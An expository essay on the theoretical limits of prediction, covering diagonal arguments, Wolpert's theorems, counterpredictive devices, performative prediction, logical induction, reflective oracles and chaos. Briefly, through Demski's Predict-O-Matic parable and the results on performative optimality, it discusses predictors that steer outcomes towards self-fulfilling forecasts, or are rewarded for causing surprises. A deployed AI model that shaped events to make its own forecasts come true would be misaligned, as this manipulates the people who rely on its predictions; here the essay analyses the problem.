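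*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that a computable logical inductor always exists, so such a predictor, unlike AIXI, can be an actual program. The guarantee is weaker than Yudkowsky's efficiency because it rules out only unlimited profits. A trader could still predict some of the market's errors and make a large but finite profit, and a trader with more computing power might exploit the market forever.

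## Proofs that no predictor can be right about everything

A trader with enough computing power might exploit a logical inductor forever, and every other computable predictor has a similar weakness. Anyone who can run the predictor can produce a sequence of bits that it gets wrong every time, however good it is. A related argument applies to predictors that are part of the world they predict, even if they have unlimited computing power. Neither argument depends on chaos, quantum physics or missing data.

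### The diagonal argument

Take any program p that reads a string of bits and always finishes with a guess, 0 or 1, about the next one. Then define a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's guess:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ)

The sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running p on the bits so far and printing the opposite of p's prediction. This makes p wrong at every step. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of changing every entry on the diagonal of a table.

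For example, the majority rule guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 1 if there is a tie. Its first five steps are:

| Step | Bits so far | Majority rule's guess | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence that defeats the majority rule alternates between 0 and 1. An alternation rule that guesses 1 first, and then always the opposite of the last bit, would predict every bit of that sequence correctly after the first. But the alternation rule gets every bit of 00000… wrong, while the majority rule gets only the first bit wrong.

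A better program might follow whichever of the two rules has made fewer mistakes, and use the majority rule if they are tied. It would make at most two mistakes on either sequence. But it is also a program, so it has an opposite sequence, which begins 01100. Adding more rules would change the opposite sequence but not eliminate it.

Predictors that output probabilities have the same problem. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg describes a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor therefore never assigns the correct bit a probability noticeably above 50%, so its log loss is at least about 1 bit per step. It could do just as well by ignoring the data and assigning 50% to each bit every time.

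The argument doesn't show that any one sequence defeats every predictor. For any computable sequence, a program that generates the sequence can predict every bit correctly. There is also no reason to expect ordinary sequences, such as daily temperatures, to do the opposite of what a particular forecaster predicts.

If p takes an hour to make each guess, a program that runs p and outputs the opposite bit takes slightly more than an hour per bit. There may be a faster way to generate the same sequence, as there is for the sequence that defeats the majority rule, which alternates between 0 and 1. Either way, a predictor with more time than p could also run p and so predict every bit correctly.

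Legg proves that one short program can eventually learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. After seeing n bits, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches the data. Nobody could use this method in practice, because after 100 bits it would need up to about 10⁶⁰ steps. But it shows that a predictor with far more resources than its targets can learn all of them.

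### The halting problem and Putnam's argument

The diagonal argument also explains why the halting problem has no general solution. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program halts. A predictor could then go through all possible programs in order, skip any whose output didn't match the bits seen so far or that would never print another bit, and predict the next bit of the first program left. On any computable sequence, it would make only finitely many mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate a program and the predictor would eventually reach one that generates the sequence. But this predictor would itself be a program, so some computable sequence would make it wrong at every step. This is a contradiction, so no program can solve the halting problem.

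In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. If there were one correct formula, Putnam argued, a machine that used it would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the two requirements that Putnam thought such a formula should meet:

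- If the data follow any computable pattern, the probability that the next observation will fit the pattern must eventually rise above 50% and stay there.
- It must be possible to calculate a number of further observations that would be enough to raise that probability above 50%.

No formula can meet both requirements, because any formula that meets the second can be used to build a computable sequence on which it fails the first. The second requirement makes it possible to calculate how many 1s in a row would make the formula give another 1 a probability above 50%. The sequence starts with that many 1s and then a 0. Repeating the calculation after each 0 gives the number of 1s to add before the next 0. If three 1s were enough each time, the sequence would be 11101110…. A formula that adapted to this pattern would need more 1s to pass 50%, and the next calculation would take that into account.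 The formula gives each of the added 0s a probability below 50%, and since there are infinitely many of them, it fails the first requirement.

Carnap replied that some of Putnam's patterns were not worth considering. One was a law that makes objects red if their position in a sequence is a prime number, which Carnap said no physicist would take seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. Putnam had already argued that existing scientific methods could discover the prime-number law, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction, because a program can learn every pattern in a suitably limited class, but the program may never learn a pattern outside that class.

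Solomonoff's forecaster, published the next year, meets the first requirement but not the second, because it isn't computable. Sterkenburg concludes that it doesn't escape Putnam's argument.

Putnam thought scientists could do better than any formula by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data and moving to the next if it fails. They would eventually settle on the true hypothesis, provided someone proposed it. Sterkenburg considers this the weak point of Putnam's case. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole method is a program, and there is a sequence that does the opposite of what it predicts. If people supply them, success depends on somebody thinking of the right one.

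### Why powerful predictors must be complex

No program can predict every sequence, but a short program might still be able to learn every fairly simple one. Legg investigated this possibility for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. But it can't learn every sequence of a given complexity, or even most of the simple ones.

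Suppose a predictor's program is 1,000 bits long, and the instruction to run it and print the opposite of each prediction takes another 50. A program of 1,050 bits then generates a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, so the predictor can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,050 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

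Legg also proved that predictors of roughly this size exist. His design includes h, the number of programs up to n bits long that produce endless output. To predict the next bit, the predictor runs all programs up to that length until h of them have produced enough bits, then follows the first one that matches the data. The value of h determines when it can stop waiting for the others. But because of the halting problem, no general method can calculate h, so an engineer building the predictor wouldn't know what value to use.

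A further difficulty comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose rules a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg showed that these include statements about how good a predictor is. For any such system, once n passes some threshold, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

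To see why, suppose someone could prove this about a program for n = 1,000,000. A search program could then go through every possible proof until it found one like this, then print the predictor it was about. The search program would need only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which might take a few thousand bits. The predictor's complexity would therefore be only a few thousand bits, but a predictor this powerful needs about a million. Legg estimated that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text.

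These results don't prevent anyone from building a powerful predictor. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, because the theory would be too difficult to analyse. Complexity is not much of an obstacle in practice either. A neural network with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160 billion bits, though size alone doesn't make it a good predictor.

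The guarantee Legg considered is also much stronger than most people need. It covers sequences that would take an extremely long time to generate, and these are the reason the predictor must be complex. For sequences that meet the 2ⁿ time limit, Legg's short program is enough.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

So far, the predictor has only observed a sequence. In the real world, a prediction is also a physical event, such as ink on paper or a signal in a wire, and it can affect what happens next.

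In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), Jenann Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that the green light will flash, the red one flashes, and vice versa. This is a counterpredictive device, a system that receives a prediction of its behaviour and does something else. The box needs only a simple circuit and could exist in a completely deterministic universe, yet even Laplace's intellect could not enter a correct prediction of which light will flash.

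The philosopher Michael Scriven published a version of this puzzle in 1965. He imagined a person who wants to prove a predictor wrong and has the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor. This person can work out the prediction without seeing it, then do the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the result depends on how fast each side can calculate. The predictor has to work out what the person will conclude about the prediction, while the person, to avoid the prediction, has to work out what the predictor will conclude about them. Either side can beat a given opponent if it calculates fast enough, but both can't be fast enough at once.

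In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) rule out a race between the predictor and the device by fixing when each acts. The predictor must write down 0 or 1 at a set time, and the device sees the answer before it acts. If P is the prediction and A is the action, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the device always does the opposite, so A = not-P. Both can hold only if P = not-P, which is impossible, so the predictor will be wrong even with unlimited information and computing power.

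The future is still fixed. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer, the device will choose 1. An observer outside the universe could foresee both events. So could the predictor, but writing 1 would cause the device to choose 0.

A universe is predictable by an insider if some part of it can correctly predict everything in advance. Rummens and Cuypers show that determinism doesn't guarantee this. They also reject Scriven's conclusion about people, because a simple machine can do the opposite of what is predicted too.

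The paradox arises only if the prediction reaches the device. Someone who keeps a prediction sealed in an envelope until the light has flashed can be right every time. Predictions can also succeed when their effects are too small to make them wrong. An astronomer's calculations have some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but not enough to spoil a forecast of its position.

If the predictor has to reveal its forecast, giving a probability instead of a definite answer helps only a little. The box could flash green whenever the stated chance of green is below 50%, and red otherwise. The predictor would then never give the light that flashes more than a 50% chance. It could limit its log loss to 1 bit by always saying 50%, but it would be badly calibrated, because the light would be red every time.

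### What an insider can know

Ismael gives another reason why determinism doesn't make a predictor inside the universe all-knowing. The laws fix the future only when combined with the total state of the universe. However many facts the predictor collects, something it hasn't observed could interfere with the outcome it predicts. It would also have to know that it had left nothing out, and no number of local observations can establish that.

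Relativity makes this problem worse. Light from the Sun takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth, and no signal can arrive sooner, so a predictor on Earth can't learn of an event on the Sun before that event can affect it. The same is true of influences from every other direction, so at any moment a predictor lacks some of the information that determines what will happen to it later.

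This rules out certainty about the future, but it doesn't explain why the predictor fails with the box. A well-shielded box on a table is easy to predict as long as the prediction stays secret. When the predictor has to reveal its answer, it fails because the prediction becomes one of the causes of the event. Ismael calls this interference, and more information about the rest of the universe wouldn't prevent it.

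In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (2025), Izolda Takács defends a different explanation by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers. He argues that if a device can carry out the same procedure as the predictor, it can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite, so neither the announcement nor the predictor's place in the universe is essential. Gijsbers bases this on Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, in which a program receives a description of itself and does the opposite of what the description implies.

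On this account, being outside the universe doesn't help a predictor if the device can run the same prediction procedure. To predict the device, the predictor would have to simulate the device simulating the predictor, and so on, and might never finish. The same regress is one objection to Omega, the very reliable predictor in thought experiments about decisions.

Gijsbers's claim and Rummens and Cuypers's claim that an outside observer could predict everything can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, if the observer uses a method that nothing inside the universe can carry out. The device then cannot work out the prediction and act against it. As with bit sequences, a predictor can succeed if it has resources that its target lacks.

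Takács argues that the underlying problem is self-prediction. Suppose a computer has complete information about a man's brain and shows him what he will decide. Reading the result changes his brain, so the calculation is out of date. A new calculation could include that change, but reading the new result would change his brain again. Takács concludes that "scientific determinism", the view that every event can in principle be calculated in advance, contradicts itself.

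The contradiction affects only this definition of determinism. It doesn't show that the universe is indeterministic, since the box with two lights follows deterministic laws. It also doesn't show that people can never predict themselves. Reading that he will eat breakfast tomorrow changes a man's brain slightly, but he will probably still eat breakfast. Some predictions are fixed points, which remain correct after people hear and act on them.

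Takács thinks free will is possible only if complete predictability fails, while Rummens and Cuypers think predictability and free will are not directly connected. A programmed box can defy predictions without having free will. And if a friend correctly predicts that you will help a neighbour fix a shed, you may still have had a choice.

### Wolpert's theorems on inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result, which holds even if the prediction is never announced and there is no box that does the opposite of what is predicted. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he treats predicting, observing and remembering as versions of one task, in which a physical device answers a yes-or-no question about the universe that contains it.

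An inference device has a setup, which includes its program, its data and the question, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup. For example, to infer whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon, a device needs one setup that always correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" and another that always correctly answers "Will it be clear?"

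Wolpert's first theorem is that every device fails to infer something. In the simplest example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer isn't "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer is "no".

The question can also be about a later state of the world. Suppose a machine gives its answer at 11:30, in a deterministic universe where different states never lead to the same later state. Let H be the set of noon states that the laws of physics would produce from all the possible 11:30 states in which the machine answers "yes". We then ask the machine whether the universe will be outside H at noon.

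If the machine answers "yes", the universe will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside H, so the answer is also wrong. Giving the machine more time to calculate, or even including the correct answer in its program, makes no difference.

The general theorem assumes only that the device is part of the universe and that both of its answers are possible. It doesn't require determinism, and it applies to finite universes without chaos and to machines that can solve the halting problem. Wolpert says that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong about what an intellect that is part of the universe could predict.

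The theorem rules out a device that can answer every question, but it doesn't apply to most ordinary questions. The set H depends on the machine's own future output, whereas the position of Jupiter hardly does. Another device might also be able to answer the question that this one can't.

Wolpert's second theorem limits how far a second device can help. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he illustrates it with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob is asked whether Alice will answer "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer "no". If Bob is right, their answers are the same, and if Alice is right, their answers are different, so they can't both be right, however intelligent they are.

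The theorem assumes that any setup of one device is compatible with any setup of the other. Two such devices can't both infer each other's conclusions. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others, so a universe can't contain two independent predictors that are each guaranteed to be right about everything else.

Wolpert's definition of inference gives a device credit even if it gets the right answer by accident. This makes his impossibility theorems stronger, since they rule out even accidental success, but it makes his positive results less useful. For example, he proves that for any single quantity with at least three possible values, some device can infer it, provided that the possible histories of the universe can be put in a numbered list. But an engineer wouldn't recognise the device in the proof as a forecasting machine.

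The second theorem is much weaker if the devices don't have to be right with certainty. Wolpert constructs an example in which two devices predict each other with accuracy as close to perfect as anyone likes. The combinations of setups in which they can't both be right are still possible, but they are very rare.

The limit is stricter when those combinations are common. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. If each device has two setups, and all four combinations are equally likely, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Two equally accurate devices can therefore each score at most 1/2, which means correctly answering 75% of the questions about each other on average. They can do this by always being right about one of the two possible questions and guessing at the other.

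## Predictions that change what they predict

The box with two lights makes every definite prediction it receives false, but most things that react to predictions falsify them less reliably. If a radio station warns of a traffic jam, some drivers take another road, which makes the jam less likely but not impossible. The station can still announce a correct probability if it accounts for the drivers' reaction.

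Let p be the probability a forecaster announces for an event, and let f(p) be the actual chance of the event once people have heard the announcement. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. The function may have one fixed point, several or none, depending on how people react.

### One correct forecast, several or none

Suppose the chance of a jam is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the chance the station announces. If it announces 90%, many drivers stay away and the chance falls to 36%. If it announces 36%, fewer stay away and the chance is 68%. The forecast is correct only when 0.9 − 0.6p = p, which gives p = 0.5625, or 56.25%.

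The station could also find this number by trial and error. If it can measure the chance that follows each announcement, and announces that chance next time, its forecasts will run 90%, 36%, 68%, 49%, 61% and so on. Each error is 60% as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 56.25%. This works because the drivers' reaction is fairly weak. If f(p) were 1 − p, the correct forecast would be 50%, but a station that started at 90% would keep alternating between 90% and 10%.

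A correct forecast of this kind is still far from perfect prediction. At 56.25%, the average log loss is 0.99 bits, barely below the 1 bit for a fair coin. Even a predictor that knew everything about the roads and the drivers could be right on at most 40% of days if it had to announce either 0% or 100%. A jam would form despite a 100% forecast on 30% of days, and the road would stay clear despite a 0% forecast on 10%.

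A bank run works the other way, because a warning makes it more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual chance is:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

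The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper starts near 60% and corrects itself as the radio station did, its forecasts will drift away from 60%. Announcing 65% makes the chance 66%, announcing 66% raises it again, and the forecasts climb towards 90%. If the newspaper starts at 55%, they fall towards 10%. In practice, this leaves 10% and 90% as the possible answers.

Suppose a contrarian is invited to a party. If a friend puts the chance of his coming below 50%, he comes with probability 90%. Otherwise he comes with probability 10%. Any forecast below 50% is too low and any other forecast is too high, so none is correct.

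### The 1954 proofs and the need for continuity

Economists have long worried about such reactions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts how Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because public predictions could defeat themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper, and Herbert Simon in another, replied with proofs that a public forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct. Simon's paper was about election forecasts, which can help the leader if voters like to join the winning side, or the trailing candidate if they feel sorry for the underdog.

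The proof requires f to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump. For a single event, the actual chance can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0%, or above 100% when the forecast is 100%. The difference f(p) − p therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. For the contrarian, f(p) − p jumps from about +0.4 to −0.4 at p = 0.5 and is never zero. When there are more than two possible outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a correct forecast if f is continuous.

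Continuity is a reasonable assumption for a large crowd. If a million voters each have their own threshold for changing their minds, moving a forecast from 50% to 51% will affect only a few of them. The assumption is less reasonable when one rule determines what happens. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. A student just below the cut-off gets help that a nearly identical student just above it does not, so the actual probability of the predicted outcome can jump at that point.

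The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it without knowing how people will react.

### Why accuracy doesn't decide between fixed points

The table gives the average log loss for four forecasts of the bank run:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Average log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 |

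The 10% and 90% forecasts are both correct and have the same loss, so a newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the harmless one over the one that will probably ruin the bank.

Sometimes nearly any forecast would come true. A baker who expects to sell 40 loaves will bake 40 and sell them all, even if 80 customers each wanted one. A forecast of 10 or 70 would have been just as accurate. The baker's perfect record doesn't show that half the customers went home without bread.

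Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored the problem in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine to make accurate predictions about anything, and an intern worries that it will have to choose between several self-fulfilling prophecies. If it predicts that shares will rise, for example, people will buy them. A mathematician replies that the machine doesn't choose anything, because its learning algorithm only moves each prediction closer to what happened last time, and might cycle without ever reaching a fixed point. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders profit by knowing what others don't. Such a market can reward people for causing surprises, as when someone bets on a company's collapse and then sabotages it.

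Demski didn't intend any character to be completely right. The traffic forecasts support both the intern and the mathematician, because the same correction settles down when f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p and alternates forever when f(p) = 1 − p. The economist's worry applies only if, besides a reaction to forecasts, parts of the machine compete for credit and have some way of acting on the world.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

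*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning. It defines a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the process as a loop in which developers fit a model to data, people react to the model, and the data change.

A model in this loop is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the data that the model itself produces. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would do better on the data the alternative would produce than the model does on its own. With a score such as log loss, the stable forecasts of the bank run are exactly the fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. The optimal forecast is about 97%, even though publishing it would lead to a different probability of a run.

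The 97% forecast scores better because an announcement affects the score both through its accuracy and by making the event easier or harder to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these two mechanisms learning and steering. Near a fixed point, a small exaggeration of size d lowers the score through lost accuracy by an amount proportional to d². But if it pushes the event towards certainty, it also raises the score by an amount proportional to d. When d is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss, so some exaggeration nearly always improves the score.

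A scoring rule is proper if honest forecasts score best on average, as they do under log loss. This guarantee fails when forecasts influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such influence, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

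Choosing a different proper score helps only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how smoothly people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. When there are several fixed points, as in the bank example, every strictly proper score also gives one of the extremes a better score than the middle one. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the announced and actual probabilities averaged 0.10 for the best-scoring forecasts.

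For an event with only two outcomes, some scores keep the error as small as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But these scores must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

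A better solution is to change what the forecaster optimises. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the actual chance fixed while adjusting the forecast, then updating the chance to match the new forecast and repeating. The forecaster gets no credit for influencing the outcome, so if the process settles, it does so at a fixed point. The radio station did this by trial and error, and something similar can happen when developers retrain a model on recent data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to a wide class of learning methods. It shows that a method converges to performative stability if its average disadvantage relative to the best single model in hindsight shrinks towards zero.

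These results make honest forecasts easier to obtain, but they don't improve the outcome. The newspaper still ends up at 90% if it happens to start at 65%, and at 10% if it starts at 55%. A stable model can also be a poor predictor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the usual methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the highest loss. Someone still has to decide which outcome is desirable, because the accuracy score doesn't measure that.

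### Four methods for predictors that face themselves or each other

The contrarian has no fixed point, and a predictor that reasons about itself, or about another predictor, can easily end up in the same position. Researchers have found several ways round this, each of which requires giving something up:

| Method | Input | Output | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised calibration | Past forecasts and outcomes | A forecast with a random element | Any assurance that forecasts are informative |
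| Logical induction | Trading programs and a growing list of proved statements | A daily price for each statement | Speed, and certainty about some statements |
| Reflective oracle | A program and a probability | Whether the program returns 1 more or less often than that | Computability, and definite answers to some questions |
| Embedded AIXI | Past observations and the agent's own past actions | Probabilities for the next observation and action | Computability |

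#### Randomised forecasts

An opponent who knows a forecaster's method can ruin its calibration, as the box with two lights could. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can prevent this by randomising its forecasts, as long as the opponent has to act before seeing the random choice. It can then keep its stated probabilities close to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

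One way to do this is to record how often the event happens after each possible forecast. The forecaster looks for two neighbouring values, such as 49% and 50%, where the event has happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. It then picks one of the two at random. When the event happens, a lower pick makes that value's record worse and a higher pick makes that value's record better. When it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds for the random pick, the opponent can't make the errors build up.

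The contrarian at the party is harder to predict because he hears the actual forecast. Suppose his friend announces 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The contrarian comes to 90% of the parties in the first group and 10% of those in the second, so he comes to half of them overall. Rounded to the nearest percent, the forecasts all become 50% and look perfectly calibrated, but each of the two original forecasts is off by about 40 percentage points.

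Perdomo uses this kind of randomness to find calibrated forecasts without assuming that people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster runs a calibration method for n rounds, saves the rule from each round, and then picks one of the saved rules at random for every new forecast. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds halves it. The guarantee covers a set of tests chosen in advance, and the methods Perdomo uses as examples need tests that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

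A calibrated forecast can have a much larger error than a slightly miscalibrated one. In Perdomo's main example, the actual chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a slightly higher number passes every calibration test of this kind, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can produce here. Announcing 0% every time is wrong by one percentage point, but its average squared error is only 0.01, so most people would prefer it.

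#### Logical induction

Logical inductors, the markets in mathematical statements that no efficient trader can exploit without limit, can also price statements about themselves. One such statement is "On day n, the price of this statement is below 50 cents", which pays a dollar if true. Traders should buy if the price is 30 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell if it is 70 cents, because the statement is then false. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, who introduced logical induction in 2016, proved that the prices of such statements approach 50 cents as n grows.

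The market avoids the contrarian's jump by requiring every trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader can buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, but can't switch from buying everything at 49.9 to selling everything at 50.1. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set of prices leaves the traders, taken together, with almost nothing to gain that day, whichever statements turn out to be true. The program searches through possible prices until it finds such a set.

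The search makes the program far too slow for practical use. It also can't predict whether the self-referring statement will be true on a given day. Its best price is near 50 cents, which gives a log loss of about 1 bit each time.

#### Reflective oracles

Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that tries to predict the other by running it, neither will finish. A standard halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts, doesn't solve this, because it can't in general predict programs that consult it.

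*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A program gives the oracle another program, M, and a probability, p. The oracle answers 1 if M's probability of returning 1 is greater than p, and 0 if it is lower. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

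This freedom lets the oracle handle a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite. Suppose M queries whether M will return 1 with a probability above 50%, then returns 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if it gives each answer half the time, M returns 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and at exactly that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer at random. If the threshold were 70% instead, the oracle would answer 1 with a probability of 30%, so M would return 1 with a probability of 70%.

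Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all such questions at once. They also show that players who use one to choose their best action will play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the coin game, both players choose heads half the time, and each knows the other's probabilities but can't predict the other's next move.

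When a game has several Nash equilibria, reflective oracles don't determine which one people should play, because each equilibrium has some reflective oracle that produces it. For example, two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. They would crash if one relied on an oracle that produces the keep-left equilibrium and the other on an oracle that produces the keep-right one.

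*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to justify the assumption that all players share one reflective oracle. No program can replace such an oracle, but for some of these oracles a program can make a series of guesses that converges on the right answers, although its output never shows how close the guesses are.

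#### An AIXI that predicts itself

AIXI, the incomputable ideal agent, can't include itself in its model of the world, which becomes a problem when other agents are trying to predict it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's hypotheses about an environment with hypotheses about a whole universe that includes the agent. The new agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs about both. Simpler universes start with more weight, as in Solomonoff's theory.

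The agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. This is hard to ensure because an agent that considers only computable universes leaves out any universe containing an incomputable agent like itself. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use reflective oracles to add these universes. Two such agents can then predict each other consistently, without an endless chain of predictions about each other's predictions.

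Self-prediction also changes how the agents behave. Suppose two identical copies of an agent must each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect. The embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. It can reason similarly about agents that merely resemble it, because a universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat a choice as evidence in this way.

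Meulemans and colleagues see their agent as a useful theoretical model of today's AI agents, since those built on large pretrained models also predict both observations and actions. But the convergence proof doesn't automatically apply to such systems, because a trained network has no reflective oracle and nobody has shown that its implicit hypotheses include the true universe with the network in it.

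## Chaos, quantum noise and missing data

A forecast that nobody hears can't affect what happens, but it can still fail because the forecaster doesn't know enough about the present. In some systems, a tiny error about the starting state soon ruins the forecast. In other cases, the forecaster has plenty of data, but the data leave out the people or events that matter.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

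Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, a property known as sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calculated how fast such differences grow in a simplified game of pinball. The board is flat and frictionless. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, form a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

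Suppose the ball's path is a small distance d to one side of the intended path. The ball then hits the curved disk where the surface's tilt differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so the ball leaves at least 2d/R away from its planned direction and is at least 2dL/R off course when it reaches the next disk. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 2 × 5/2 = 5.

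An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and 5¹² is about 244 million, so an atom-sized error grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it completely. The table shows how long the error stays below 2 cm for launches of different precision:

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error passes 2 cm | Error after those bounces |
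|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 | 1.3 cm |
| 1 micrometre | 6 | 1.6 cm |
| 1 nanometre | 10 | 1.0 cm |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11 | 0.5 cm |

Each extra bounce needs five times the precision of the one before, so making the launch a million times more precise, from 0.1 millimetres to the width of an atom, gains only eight bounces. To get from 12 bounces to 24, the player would need a launch error thousands of times smaller than a proton. More intelligence doesn't help, because the rules are simple geometry and the only difficulty is measurement.

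A forecaster who can't predict the ball's path may still be able to predict its statistics, such as how often it hits each disk. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence could do this better than people. But in more complicated chaotic systems, the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

### What quantum mechanics adds

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a momentum. The uncertainty in position (Δx) multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum (Δp) is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. AI Impacts uses the principle to argue that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, even with perfect equipment.

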